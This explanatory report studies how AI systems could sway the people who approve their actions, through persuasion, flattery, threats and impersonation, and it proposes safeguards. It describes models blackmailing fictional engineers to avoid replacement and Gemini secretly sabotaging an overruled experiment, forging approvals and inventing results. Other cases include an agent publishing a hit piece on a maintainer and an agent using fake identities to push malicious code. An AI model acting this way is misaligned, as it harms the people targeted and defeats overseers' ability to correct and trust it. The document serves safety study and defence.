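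The fading of persuasion gives the gatekeeper only limited protection, because she can sign a three-year contract in a moment and still be bound by it after the effect wears off. Averages can also understate the effect on individual decisions. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

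However, none of the participants had instructions to refuse, and a gatekeeper can refuse without offering a counterargument. A reader of Tuxedage's report compared the AI player's task to getting a hostile two-year-old to eat vegetables. The child is far less intelligent than the adult but can still win by saying no. Tuxedage similarly advises gatekeepers to decide beforehand not to release the AI whatever happens, and to give half-hearted replies to difficult questions.

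A written rule, such as the one requiring three current market prices, lets an approver do this without being childish, because a persuasive argument can't replace a missing price. The AI system would have to forge a price, which a colleague can check, or argue that the rule doesn't apply this time because a hospital is about to run out of gloves. Shortages do happen, so the company needs an exception for them, but deciding when the exception applies takes the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace. A rule that sends every claimed emergency to someone who has not been talking to the AI system would be harder to argue away.

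The gatekeeper in the game had to stay for two hours, while an approver can sometimes stop reading. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments outside a paid survey. But an approver often needs the AI system to answer questions about the contract as part of her job, so she can't always walk away. The company can instead limit the length and speed of the system's messages. The 2026 results suggest that these limits would remove the AI's advantage over a good human advocate, though the approver could still be persuaded, because the AI moved people by almost 10 points even with them in place.

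The most serious difference from the box game is what counts as success for the human. A gatekeeper can win the game by refusing everything, but an approver who did that would leave hospitals without supplies. She has to consent hundreds of times a year, and the AI system can truthfully tell her what harm each refusal will do. It can also get a bad contract approved without changing her principles, because it only has to make the contract look like the many good ones she signs.

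The gatekeeper and the AI system also deal with each other for months. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that AI systems don't tire, can continue a conversation for as long as the other person will, and can adjust their approach using what they learned from other people. It is still unknown whether long contact makes them more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question in their 2026 paper, since most of the persuasion they measured had faded by the follow-up.

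The quiz experiment suggests the opposite. Claude's success rate fell by about one percentage point with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer, while the human persuaders' rate stayed level. After quiz takers had seen through one such attempt, they followed Claude's advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. But Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time. The controller would have far fewer chances to lose trust in an AI system that gave her sound advice on 99 contracts and misled her on the hundredth.

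Personal information about the target has so far made models only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, models that knew a participant's initial opinion, the reasons for it and in some cases details such as age and party gained less than one point on average. Tuxedage, however, advises against playing friends, because someone who knows the gatekeeper can tailor the arguments better. The experiments are much better evidence than a player's impression, but they tested only short profiles of strangers. Nobody has tested a system with a record of every contract an approver has signed and every objection she has raised.

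Debate champions moved people by only 8 points, so beating them is a lower standard than it sounds. Persuasiveness also doesn't seem to rise steeply as models grow. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training with ten times more computing power adds 1.6 points. Among models that companies had refined with their own methods, the researchers found no reliable gain from size, and two versions of GPT-4o thought to be equally large differed by 3.5 points. They also cite communication theories that say argument can move people only so far.

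This counts against the idea that persuasion will soon become irresistible just because models get bigger. It can't settle Yudkowsky's claim, which was about a mind far beyond any human's. The more pressing danger for the hospital company is that an AI system with ordinary persuasive ability will occasionally get a gatekeeper to approve something they should have refused.

### How small chances add up

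Let p be the chance that one attempt wins a consent the approver should have refused. If attempts are independent, which means that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

No experiment has measured p for a trained approver, so the values below are assumptions. The columns show the results if the AI system argues for a bad contract 50 times in a year, or on all 1,000 contracts.

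| Chance of success per attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | over 99.9% |

An approver who resists 999 of every 1,000 attempts is very good by the standards of any experiment described here, but over 1,000 attempts she is more likely than not to give way at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk depends on why they aren't. One reason is that some people are easier to persuade than others. Suppose that one approver in ten gives way 1 per cent of the time and the other nine never do. The average success rate on a first attempt is 0.1 per cent, but after 1,000 attempts the chance that a randomly chosen approver has given way is 10 per cent, not the 63 per cent that independence would imply. Repetition works only on the people who were persuadable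 to begin with. This is somewhat reassuring for a company with one approver, but much less so for a developer whose system argues with thousands of approvers at different companies, because some of them will be persuadable.

If the AI system learns from its failures, the table understates the risk. With a success rate that starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 16 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

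A system can also draft many replies and send only the most persuasive one, and the approver has no way to notice the ones it discarded. In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model write at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, while a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

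Her best protection is that a failed attempt can give the system away. Suppose p is 0.1 per cent, she recognises 5 per cent of failed attempts as attempts to mislead her, and the company withdraws the system the first time she reports one. Each attempt is then about fifty times more likely to end the series than to succeed. With d as the chance of recognising a failed attempt, the chance that the system ever succeeds, however long it keeps trying, is

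p / (p + (1 − p) × d) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2 per cent

Withdrawing a system that handles all the company's purchasing is expensive, and a misleading argument looks much like an honest mistake. If managers treat every reported argument as a mistake, correct the contract and keep using the system, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds returns to 63 per cent.

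## Flattery and its effect on executives and directors

A hospital's financial controller can check an argument about a contract against prices and delivery records, but she has no similar way to check a supplier's claim that she has the sharpest eye in hospital purchasing. The compliment isn't about the contract, and it may well be partly true.

Psychologists treat flattery as one form of *ingratiation*. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) defines ingratiation as behaviour that makes someone more likeable to another person or wins that person's favour. Nearly all researchers count praise and agreement as ingratiation, and some also count doing favours. Agreement includes endorsing an opinion that the speaker only half shares. It works as indirect praise because it implies that the other person has good judgement.

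Flattery gains influence because people tend to like those who seem to think well of them, and because they feel they owe something in return for a compliment. The controller can return the compliment by taking the supplier's side.

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled earlier studies and found that, on average, ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of someone's performance and did significantly more to make them like that person. The controller might therefore grow fond of a sales director without thinking much better of the gloves he sells, though she may also be more willing to excuse a late delivery.

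*Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online guide to research on career success, lists Gordon's results by tactic. Flattery had an effect of 0.31 standard deviations, agreement 0.23 and favours 0.05. If judgements follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means the average flatterer does better than about 62 per cent of people who don't flatter. However, the guide adds that laboratory studies found much larger effects than field studies, where the average effect was negative. A reply in the discussion below the guide points out that this difference disappears once the analysis accounts for how obvious the ingratiation was, so clumsy flattery at work may fail.

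### Why the target rarely discounts it

Powerful people receive more flattery because they have more to give. They may also find it easier to believe. Georgesen and Harris (1998), in *Whyʼs My Boss Always Holding Me Down*, pooled studies of power and performance ratings and found that people with more power rated themselves more favourably and others less favourably. A compliment to a powerful person therefore matches what she already thinks of herself. This is only indirect evidence that flattery works better on the powerful, since the analysis covered ratings, not reactions to praise.

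Park and colleagues review research on why people readily recognise flattery aimed at others but don't see through flattery aimed at themselves. Someone who hears praise tends to search her memory for successes that confirm it, and thinks less about the speaker's motive. If several people praise the same quality, she concludes that the opinion is widely held. But twenty suppliers competing for her signature all have the same reason to praise her, and competition gives each a reason to exaggerate.

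Skilled flatterers also disguise their flattery. They may first mention a group that they and the target both belong to, or present the compliment as a request for advice, as when a supplier asks the controller how she spots weak clauses so quickly.

Recognising flattery gives only partial protection. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), studied obviously insincere compliments. People consciously discount such compliments, but some of the favourable effect can remain (HKUST, 2010). In one experiment, described in an HKUST research brochure, 55 students received a leaflet full of blatant flattery from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions, and questioned them again three days later. The abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even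 Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* reports that the instant reactions had more influence than the considered opinions.

The students in the experiment had little reason to resist a shop that didn't exist, so the results can't show how a controller would treat a $100,000 contract. They do give reason to doubt that recognizing insincere flattery protects a person from it.

### Flattery and seats on company boards

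Boards are a closer comparison, because directors are supposed to challenge management and sometimes refuse it. Management researchers James Westphal and Ithai Stern studied how people get onto boards.

Kellogg Insight's *Ingratiating Behavior Provides Alternative Path to the Boardroom* (2008) describes a 2006 paper. The researchers asked more than 1,000 managers at 350 large and mid-sized American companies how often they praised their chief executive, agreed with him or did him favours. They also asked the chief executives how each manager behaved. Two years later they asked directors on nominating committees whom the chief executives had recommended for board seats.

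For a second paper, they asked 760 outside directors (board members who are not company managers) at 300 companies how they treated one another. Women in Management Review's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence* (2007) reports that within two years, 169 of them gained a seat on another board where a fellow director was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee.

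| Study | Change in behaviour over a year | Rise in the chance of a board seat |
|---|---|---|
| Westphal and Stern, 2006 | One fewer challenge to the chief executive on strategy, two more compliments, one personal favour | 64% |
| Westphal and Stern, 2007 | One fewer disagreement on strategy, a couple more compliments, one extra favour | over 70% |
| Westphal and Stern, 2007 | Advice or information given seven times instead of twice | about 30% |

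These are relative increases, so a 70 per cent increase would raise a 10 per cent chance to 17 per cent. That is still a large increase for two compliments, a favour and a withheld objection. *Butter Your Way to the Top* (Conner, 2007) reports that ingratiation was the strongest predictor of new appointments in the second study.

Directors who monitored management more closely, as shareholders need them to, were less likely to gain a seat on another board. The survey counted, for example, how often a director had constructively criticised a proposal from management.

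Westphal and Stern found that women and directors from ethnic minorities gained less from the same amount of flattery or advice and lost more for the same amount of monitoring. Twenty of the 131 women (about 15 per cent) and 11 of the 81 minority directors (about 14 per cent) gained a board seat, compared with 22 per cent of all the directors. If this carries over to approval gates, some approvers would be penalised more than others for the same refusal, and an attacker could work out which ones.

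For a 2010 study, the two researchers surveyed 134 chief executives and 765 board members about ways to boost a boss's ego without arousing suspicion, CBS News reports. Executives who used subtle flattery and agreement were more likely to win board seats at other companies, according to Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010). This fits Gordon's finding that the effect of ingratiation depends on how obvious it is.

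### Chief executives who keep a failing strategy

The board studies measured what flatterers gained. Park and colleagues measured what happened to the people they flattered.

In January 2001, researchers surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 American companies, and 572 replied. After the researchers excluded those who left within three years and those for whom they had too little information from directors, 451 remained. They also received replies from 3,135 managers and directors, many at other companies, who dealt with these chief executives.

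These colleagues reported that, over the previous year, they had on average overstated the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.64 times and agreed with his view without fully sharing it 3.31 times. One manager recalled congratulating a chief executive on leading his company through a rough patch. The manager didn't mention that conditions in the industry had also been improving, which might have been the main cause of the recovery. This kind of flattery resembles the glove briefing, in which every statement was true.

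To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked chief executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership, then subtracted the average rating that colleagues gave them on the same questions. They measured change in strategy over two years using the company's range of products, its debt, and its spending on things such as advertising, research and equipment.

Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident. Overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy when their companies performed worse than competitors, and those companies tended to keep performing badly. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was weak, at 0.24, so flattery alone accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in overconfidence.

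Flattery could eventually cost the chief executive his job. At companies that were already performing poorly, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64 per cent. (The match with the 64 per cent in the 2006 paper is a coincidence.)

Colleagues' ratings of a chief executive's ability had no significant relationship with how much they flattered him, which is evidence against the explanation that weak chief executives attract flattery. The results also held when the researchers controlled for narcissism and, for 313 chief executives, for their overconfidence the year before, so the results are less likely to be due to vain people seeking out flatterers.

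The researchers also tested a third possibility, that flatterers hide bad news. They counted how often colleagues passed on negative information about performance, competitors and the strategy itself, and found that flattered chief executives heard about as much of it as others did but kept the strategy anyway. Park and colleagues suggest that overconfident leaders blame poor results on the industry or on subordinates who carried out the plan badly. At an approval gate, a complete and accurate briefing would therefore not necessarily undo the effect of flattery.

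In one study, chief executives who sought advice from people who were not their friends, or whose professional background differed from their own, changed strategy more. An approver could easily copy this habit, though the study can't show that the advice caused the change.

### What the surveys can't settle

Park and colleagues didn't randomly assign chief executives to receive flattery, so something they didn't measure could have caused both the flattery and the strategy. They ran the survey before measuring strategy, which makes it less likely that the strategy caused the flattery. More than half of the people they approached didn't reply. A statistical test showed no sign that this distorted the results, but the test relies on assumptions.

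Respondents also had to remember and admit their own insincerity. Their reports are more credible than one might expect, because colleagues' counts of the compliments they had exaggerated agreed closely with chief executives' counts of the compliments they had received. The measure of overconfidence is more doubtful. It treats colleagues' opinion as the truth, so a chief executive who really is better than colleagues think counts as overconfident.

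The 64 per cent increase in dismissals is the least reliable figure. It comes from a chain of estimates from flattery through overconfidence, strategy and performance to dismissal, and the statistical evidence for the whole chain is much weaker than for its first link. The researchers also excluded everyone who left within three years, including any chief executive whom a board had dismissed quickly. They studied only American companies and note that overconfidence may take other forms elsewhere. Westphal and Stern worked on all four of these studies, so the studies are not four independent confirmations.

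### From chief executives to approvers of AI

The controller has far less status than a chief executive, but she attracts flattery because she controls something that suppliers want. Praise is also a poor sign of loyalty. Chief Executive's *CEOs Beware* reports on an analysis of 3,895 relationships between chief executives and managers. Managers who complimented their boss more were also more likely to criticise that boss to journalists.

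The harm that Park and colleagues measured was a failure to change course, not a single bad approval. The controller may therefore be most vulnerable to flattery when she decides on renewals, such as another three years with a supplier she chose or another year with an AI system she recommended. Colleagues who congratulated her on the original choice have made it harder for her to admit that it was a mistake.

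An AI system can flatter her far more often than any colleague can. If each of its 1,000 briefings a year contained one exaggerated compliment, it would flatter her as often as about 275 of the colleagues in the chief executives' survey combined. She would probably stop noticing most of the compliments, and a thousand from one source should persuade her less than a thousand from many people. But if her email assistant and her spreadsheet run on the same model as the purchasing system, she may mistake one model's opinion, repeated by all three, for a consensus.

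Sycophancy can be a by-product of training on human approval, without being aimed at any decision. Such a system would praise the controller as warmly over a good contract as over a bad one, and would do harm slowly as her confidence grew. A system that used flattery to obtain a particular approval would flatter her mostly when she was considering contracts she ought to refuse.

The evidence is stronger for flattery as a by-product of training than for flattery aimed at getting an approver to consent to a particular action. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings came closer to targeted flattery because it singled out susceptible users, but it learned to win good ratings, not a real approver's consent. The studies of executives show people flattering others who could do them a specific favour, but they did not test flattery by AI.

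A company could test whether its own AI system flatters executives more when it briefs them on a flawed contract. It could give the system pairs of contracts that are identical except for one serious flaw, then count the compliments and expressions of agreement in each briefing. A higher count for the flawed contracts would be a warning sign, even if no one could show that the system had a plan.

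Praise from an AI system is easier to deal with than praise from a colleague, because the company can have remarks about the controller removed from a briefing before she sees it. Agreement is harder to remove, because the controller is sometimes right and the system should tell her so. If she writes down her own view first to guard against anchoring, she should keep it from the system until it has filed its assessment, so that it can't adjust the assessment to match her view.

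Park and colleagues expect flattery to do the most harm where people lack clear, objective information about their performance. An audit of the prices she approved would give the controller that information. Someone who approves a risk assessment at an AI developer has no equivalent check, because a year without a disaster is weak evidence that the judgement was sound.

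## AI systems that threatened or pressured the people who could refuse them

An approver who sees through flattery or a weak argument can refuse without harm to herself, but an AI system that has read her private email could threaten to reveal what it found if she refuses. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude Opus 4, had made this kind of threat against a fictional engineer in most runs of a staged test.

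### The affair and the planned replacement

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, describes a test set at a fictional company. Researchers gave the model the role of an assistant there and access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The researchers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

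Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, and more often when they implied that its values differed. Earlier Claude models also used blackmail, but less often.

The researchers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or acceptance. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to plead its case, for example by emailing decision-makers. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, quotes Anthropic's judgement that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model. An AI system usually has more than two options when an approver refuses a contract, because it can revise the contract and try again.

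The better-known figure of 96 per cent comes from a separate Anthropic study, reported in June 2025, which tested models from several developers. According to NDTV, the researchers found that models acted as malicious insiders when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals, and called this *agentic misalignment*. In one scenario, a company planned to wipe the model. The model threatened to reveal an executive's affair, writing to him, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential", according to VentureBeat.

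According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The Decoder adds that Claude's figure came from a text-only version of the test and that the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models, so small differences between developers mean little.

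Both tests measured how often models made threats. The engineer and the executive were fictional, so the tests can't show how often a real person would have given in.

### What Anthropic trained and what a zero means

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic later reduced the behaviour. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had used ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools for sending email or editing files. The researchers think the model therefore reverted to patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

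Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI assistant resisted a similar temptation. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

In another set of examples, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a considered answer. These examples worked as well as the best ones modelled on the test, with a twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, the researchers used fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants the model to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not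 specifically about blackmail.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. Outside testing has produced broadly similar results. *From 8B to Frontier* covers 22 models from nine developers in scenarios of blackmail, espionage and murder. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in at most 1 per cent of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 misbehaved in 100 per cent of runs in the murder scenario.

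A developer can evidently train this behaviour out of a model in the situations it tests, but a rate of zero in those tests is weak evidence about other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour fell close to zero after training on cases much like the test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

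Models may also behave well because they recognise the test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). The test has probably become easier to recognise since newspapers reported the story of the affair. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training predated the 2025 study, so those models could not have read about it.

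Tests can miss rare behaviour. A model that made a threat in one of every 1,000 such situations would usually make no threats in 100 test runs, but copies of it would make about ten across 10,000 situations.

### Newer models that went around the person in charge

In July 2026 Lynch and colleagues described four other failures in newer models from six developers, again in simulated workplaces. They searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and adjusted them using particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank developers. They also ran each scenario only 20 times per model, so a model that never misbehaved could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

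Some models made no threats but worked around the people who overruled them. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected twice to an experiment at a fictional version of Google DeepMind. The project leader restricted its right to post messages and scheduled the experiment anyway. The model reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, so it secretly changed a file to make the experiment do nothing, then reported success. It intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight. Of the 11 other models in this scenario, only Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid an intervention, and it did so once.

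Gemini had misled the project leader by omission, but it admitted the change when she asked whether the run had used the approved files. Approvers can ask the same question, but they can't count on a truthful answer. In another variant, Gemini invented the results that the team expected and directed a reviewer to the wrong file.

In a cybersecurity scenario, the same model made unauthorised changes, forged a colleague's name as the approver and tried to create a record of authorisation afterwards. A signature that the AI system cannot produce would prevent this kind of forgery.

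Models also helped users evade approvers. In one scenario, a company founder's lawyer told him not to send investors a payout figure until she approved it. GPT-5.5 sent it for him anyway, and later removed a $35,000 payment to the founder from the company's records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

The case closest to blackmail also began with a user's request. A board member wanted her colleague Raj to vote with her on a pay package, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for confidential material about him. The model found a restricted personnel note about an inquiry into Raj's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. It told her she had "immense leverage" and drafted a threat that only Raj would recognise as one. Lynch and colleagues report a single transcript and give no rate. But it shows that a test of whether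 models blackmail people to save themselves can miss a model that would help a user blackmail someone.

Claude Opus 4.5 put gentler pressure on an employee while working as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. It found evidence that the company was overstating a safety result, but company leaders told it to drop the matter, and the email system blocked its message to outside auditors. It then gave the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, warned her that the files might soon disappear, and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. It also told her several times that she didn't have to act and warned her that she could lose her job. Its concern was legitimate, but it got a frightened employee to take the matter outside the company after her employer had stopped it from doing so itself.

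A company might ask a second AI model to watch for such behaviour, but the second model may share the first one's objections. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. When the correct label would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When the correct label would protect the refusals, it gave the wrong one 16.7 per cent of the time. Under a stricter definition of the labels, the error rate in the first case fell from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, largely because the model mostly stopped giving a usable label.

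### MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Outsiders can propose changes to its code, and maintainers such as Shambaugh accept or reject them.

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun, apparently run by an AI agent, proposed a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. The account replied publicly, "Judge the code, not the coder," and linked to an article it had published accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the reply in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

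Shambaugh later examined the account's activity and described it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the 1,100-word article eight hours in. It later published an apology but did not take the article down.

Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a public reply. He was unusually well prepared: he had already recognised the author as an AI agent, so he had no reason to fear a human stalker, and he had removed his personal information from data brokers. He writes that the reply has worked for now, but that the next thousand targets won't be ready.

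The agent's operator then came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog published the account. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions, and used models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before publication, and claimed that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but left it running for six days.

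A personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole. The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had first appeared.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human posed as an AI at 5 per cent. The agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them, the posts contained obvious factual errors, and the agent attacked nobody else. But the operator is anonymous and can't be verified, could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and may have wanted attention. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but notes that an operator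 could easily tell it to.

Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the target whether the agent acted alone or on its operator's orders, because personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. The distinction matters more for prevention. If the agent acted alone, its developers and operator needed to restrain it, whereas if the operator ordered the attack, a person used an efficient tool to harass someone.

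### The invented supporters of a malicious change

A second software maintainer came under pressure in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in ten of those runs. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

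In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

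No one told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish its task, and the maintainer's refusal was blocking it. The fake identities resemble those human criminals use to deceive people who authorise payments, but they also made one agent look like a group of people who agreed with one another.

AISI advises interpreting the incident with caution. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the agents differed from the versions customers can buy. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, though the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed. Nobody had told the agent not to contact outsiders. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

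The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 was responsible for the other nine runs, about one in five of the 43 in which it took part. But those nine runs were not nine independent decisions to misbehave, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

### When a threat works

A threat works by giving its target a way to avoid harm. The AI offered the fictional executive its silence in return for cancelling the wipe. Rathbun published first, so Shambaugh had less reason to give in because the damage was already done.

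Suppose the hospital company's purchasing system reads the financial controller's email, learns that she has hidden a gambling debt from her employer, and threatens to reveal it unless she signs a bad contract. Let H be the harm that exposure would do her, b the chance she gives to exposure if she refuses, and r the chance she gives to exposure even if she signs. Signing also has a cost, c, which includes her conscience and the risk that someone discovers what she did. If she weighs only her own costs, she gives in when

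(b − r) × H > c

If H is $200,000, b is 50 per cent, r is 20 per cent and c is $30,000, the left side is $60,000, more than c, so she signs. If she thinks the blackmailer is more likely to expose her anyway or keep coming back, and r rises to 40 per cent, the left side falls to $20,000 and she refuses. A blackmailer therefore has to make both the threat and the promise of silence believable.

A threat to expose a controller unless she signs a contract is often hard to believe, because exposing her after she refuses won't get the contract signed. It also creates evidence and invites punishment. A blackmailer who only wants the contract should therefore give up once she refuses, and a controller who understands this can refuse. She has more reason to worry if exposing her would itself benefit the blackmailer, for instance by getting her replaced with someone more lenient. She should also worry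 if the blackmailer is threatening many people, since carrying out one threat makes the others more believable.

An AI system about to be wiped won't benefit from a reputation for following through on threats, but it also has little to lose by carrying one out. Its target also can't count on it to weigh costs and benefits at all. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude was falling back on stories about AIs, it might carry out a threat because the AIs in those stories do.

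Thousands of copies of one model could come to share a reputation. If one copy carried out its threat and the case was well publicised, threats from all the others would become more believable. But the publicity would also put pressure on the developer to retrain or withdraw the model, so the reputation might not be worth having for the copies as a group.

### Making threats safe to report

An approver has to notice a threat for it to influence her, unlike a misleading argument, which works best when she doesn't realize it is misleading. A company can therefore learn of nearly every threat if its approvers are willing to report them.

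The controller will be less willing to report the threat if she expects to lose her job over the debt, because reporting would then cause much of the harm the blackmailer is threatening. Suppose instead that the company promises not to punish approvers for private matters they disclose, and this cuts the harm of exposure from $200,000 to $60,000. With the original probabilities, the left side of the inequality falls to $18,000, which is less than the $30,000 cost of signing, so she refuses to sign.

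As with misleading arguments, one report can end an AI system's threats if the company then withdraws the system. If a threat succeeds 20 per cent of the time and approvers report only one in ten of those they resist, a system that keeps making threats until one succeeds or is reported has about a 71 per cent chance of succeeding. If making it safe to report threats lowers the success rate to 5 per cent and raises reporting to nine in ten, that chance falls to about 6 per cent. These rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured how real approvers respond to threats from an AI system.

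The company can promise the controller that she will keep her job, but it can't save her marriage or keep a story out of the newspapers. It also shouldn't promise to forgive everything, because an approver who had taken bribes could then escape punishment by confessing once someone threatened her. It could instead promise not to punish her for private matters and to treat breaches of company rules more leniently if she reports the threat before she signs anything.

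It should also give her a short period to report a contract she has already signed under threat. Otherwise the signature becomes a second, worse secret that the blackmailer can use to demand another signature. Spies can use a compromising secret in much the same way to recruit an insider.

After the controller reports blackmail, someone else should decide on the contract, so that the controller has nothing left to give the blackmailer. A supplier could exploit that rule by threatening a strict approver to get a lenient one, so the replacement should be at least as strict and the contract should get extra scrutiny. The controller also needs a way to report that doesn't pass through the AI system, such as phoning a named director.

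The company can make threats less common by limiting what the AI system can read. In Anthropic's tests, the model found the affair in emails it could open, and in the boardroom scenario, it found the note about Raj in a restricted file. A purchasing system does not need access to the controller's personal email or her personnel record.

Those limits would not have protected Shambaugh, because the agent didn't need a secret to attack him. It researched him and published an account that got facts wrong. An organisation can make such attacks less effective by issuing refusals in its own name and answering accusations itself, so that an approver doesn't have to defend her reputation alone.

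## Impersonation and deepfakes aimed at people who authorise payments and access

An approver who phones a director to report a threat assumes the director is the person who answers. Cheap software can now copy a voice from a few minutes of recordings. Criminals can use this to pose as the hospital company's chief executive and tell the financial controller to pay a new supplier, or to pose as the controller and tell the bank to release the money.

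In a third deception, the criminals change what the controller sees, so that she approves a payment to one account while her screen shows another. Checking who is asking doesn't protect her, because the request is genuine.

### The video call at Arup

In January 2024 Arup, a British engineering firm, lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) through its Hong Kong office. According to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first. He then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and on their instructions made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week.

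A Hong Kong police officer told reporters that everyone the employee saw on the video call was fake (Gangcuangco, *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*). The criminals built the fakes from publicly available video and audio, according to Business Insider, and the employee discovered the fraud after about a week, when he contacted headquarters. Police had made no arrests when Hong Kong Free Press (2024) covered the case in February.

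Police said the employee felt reassured because the others on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised, Dezeen reports. But the extra faces added little evidence, because criminals who can copy one person convincingly can probably copy the others with the same tools. Suppose criminals had a one in ten chance of convincingly copying any one colleague. The chance of copying four would be one in 10,000 if each attempt were independent, but with shared tools it is probably close to one in ten. The AI agent that invented several supporters for its malicious code also relied on people treating each one as separate evidence.

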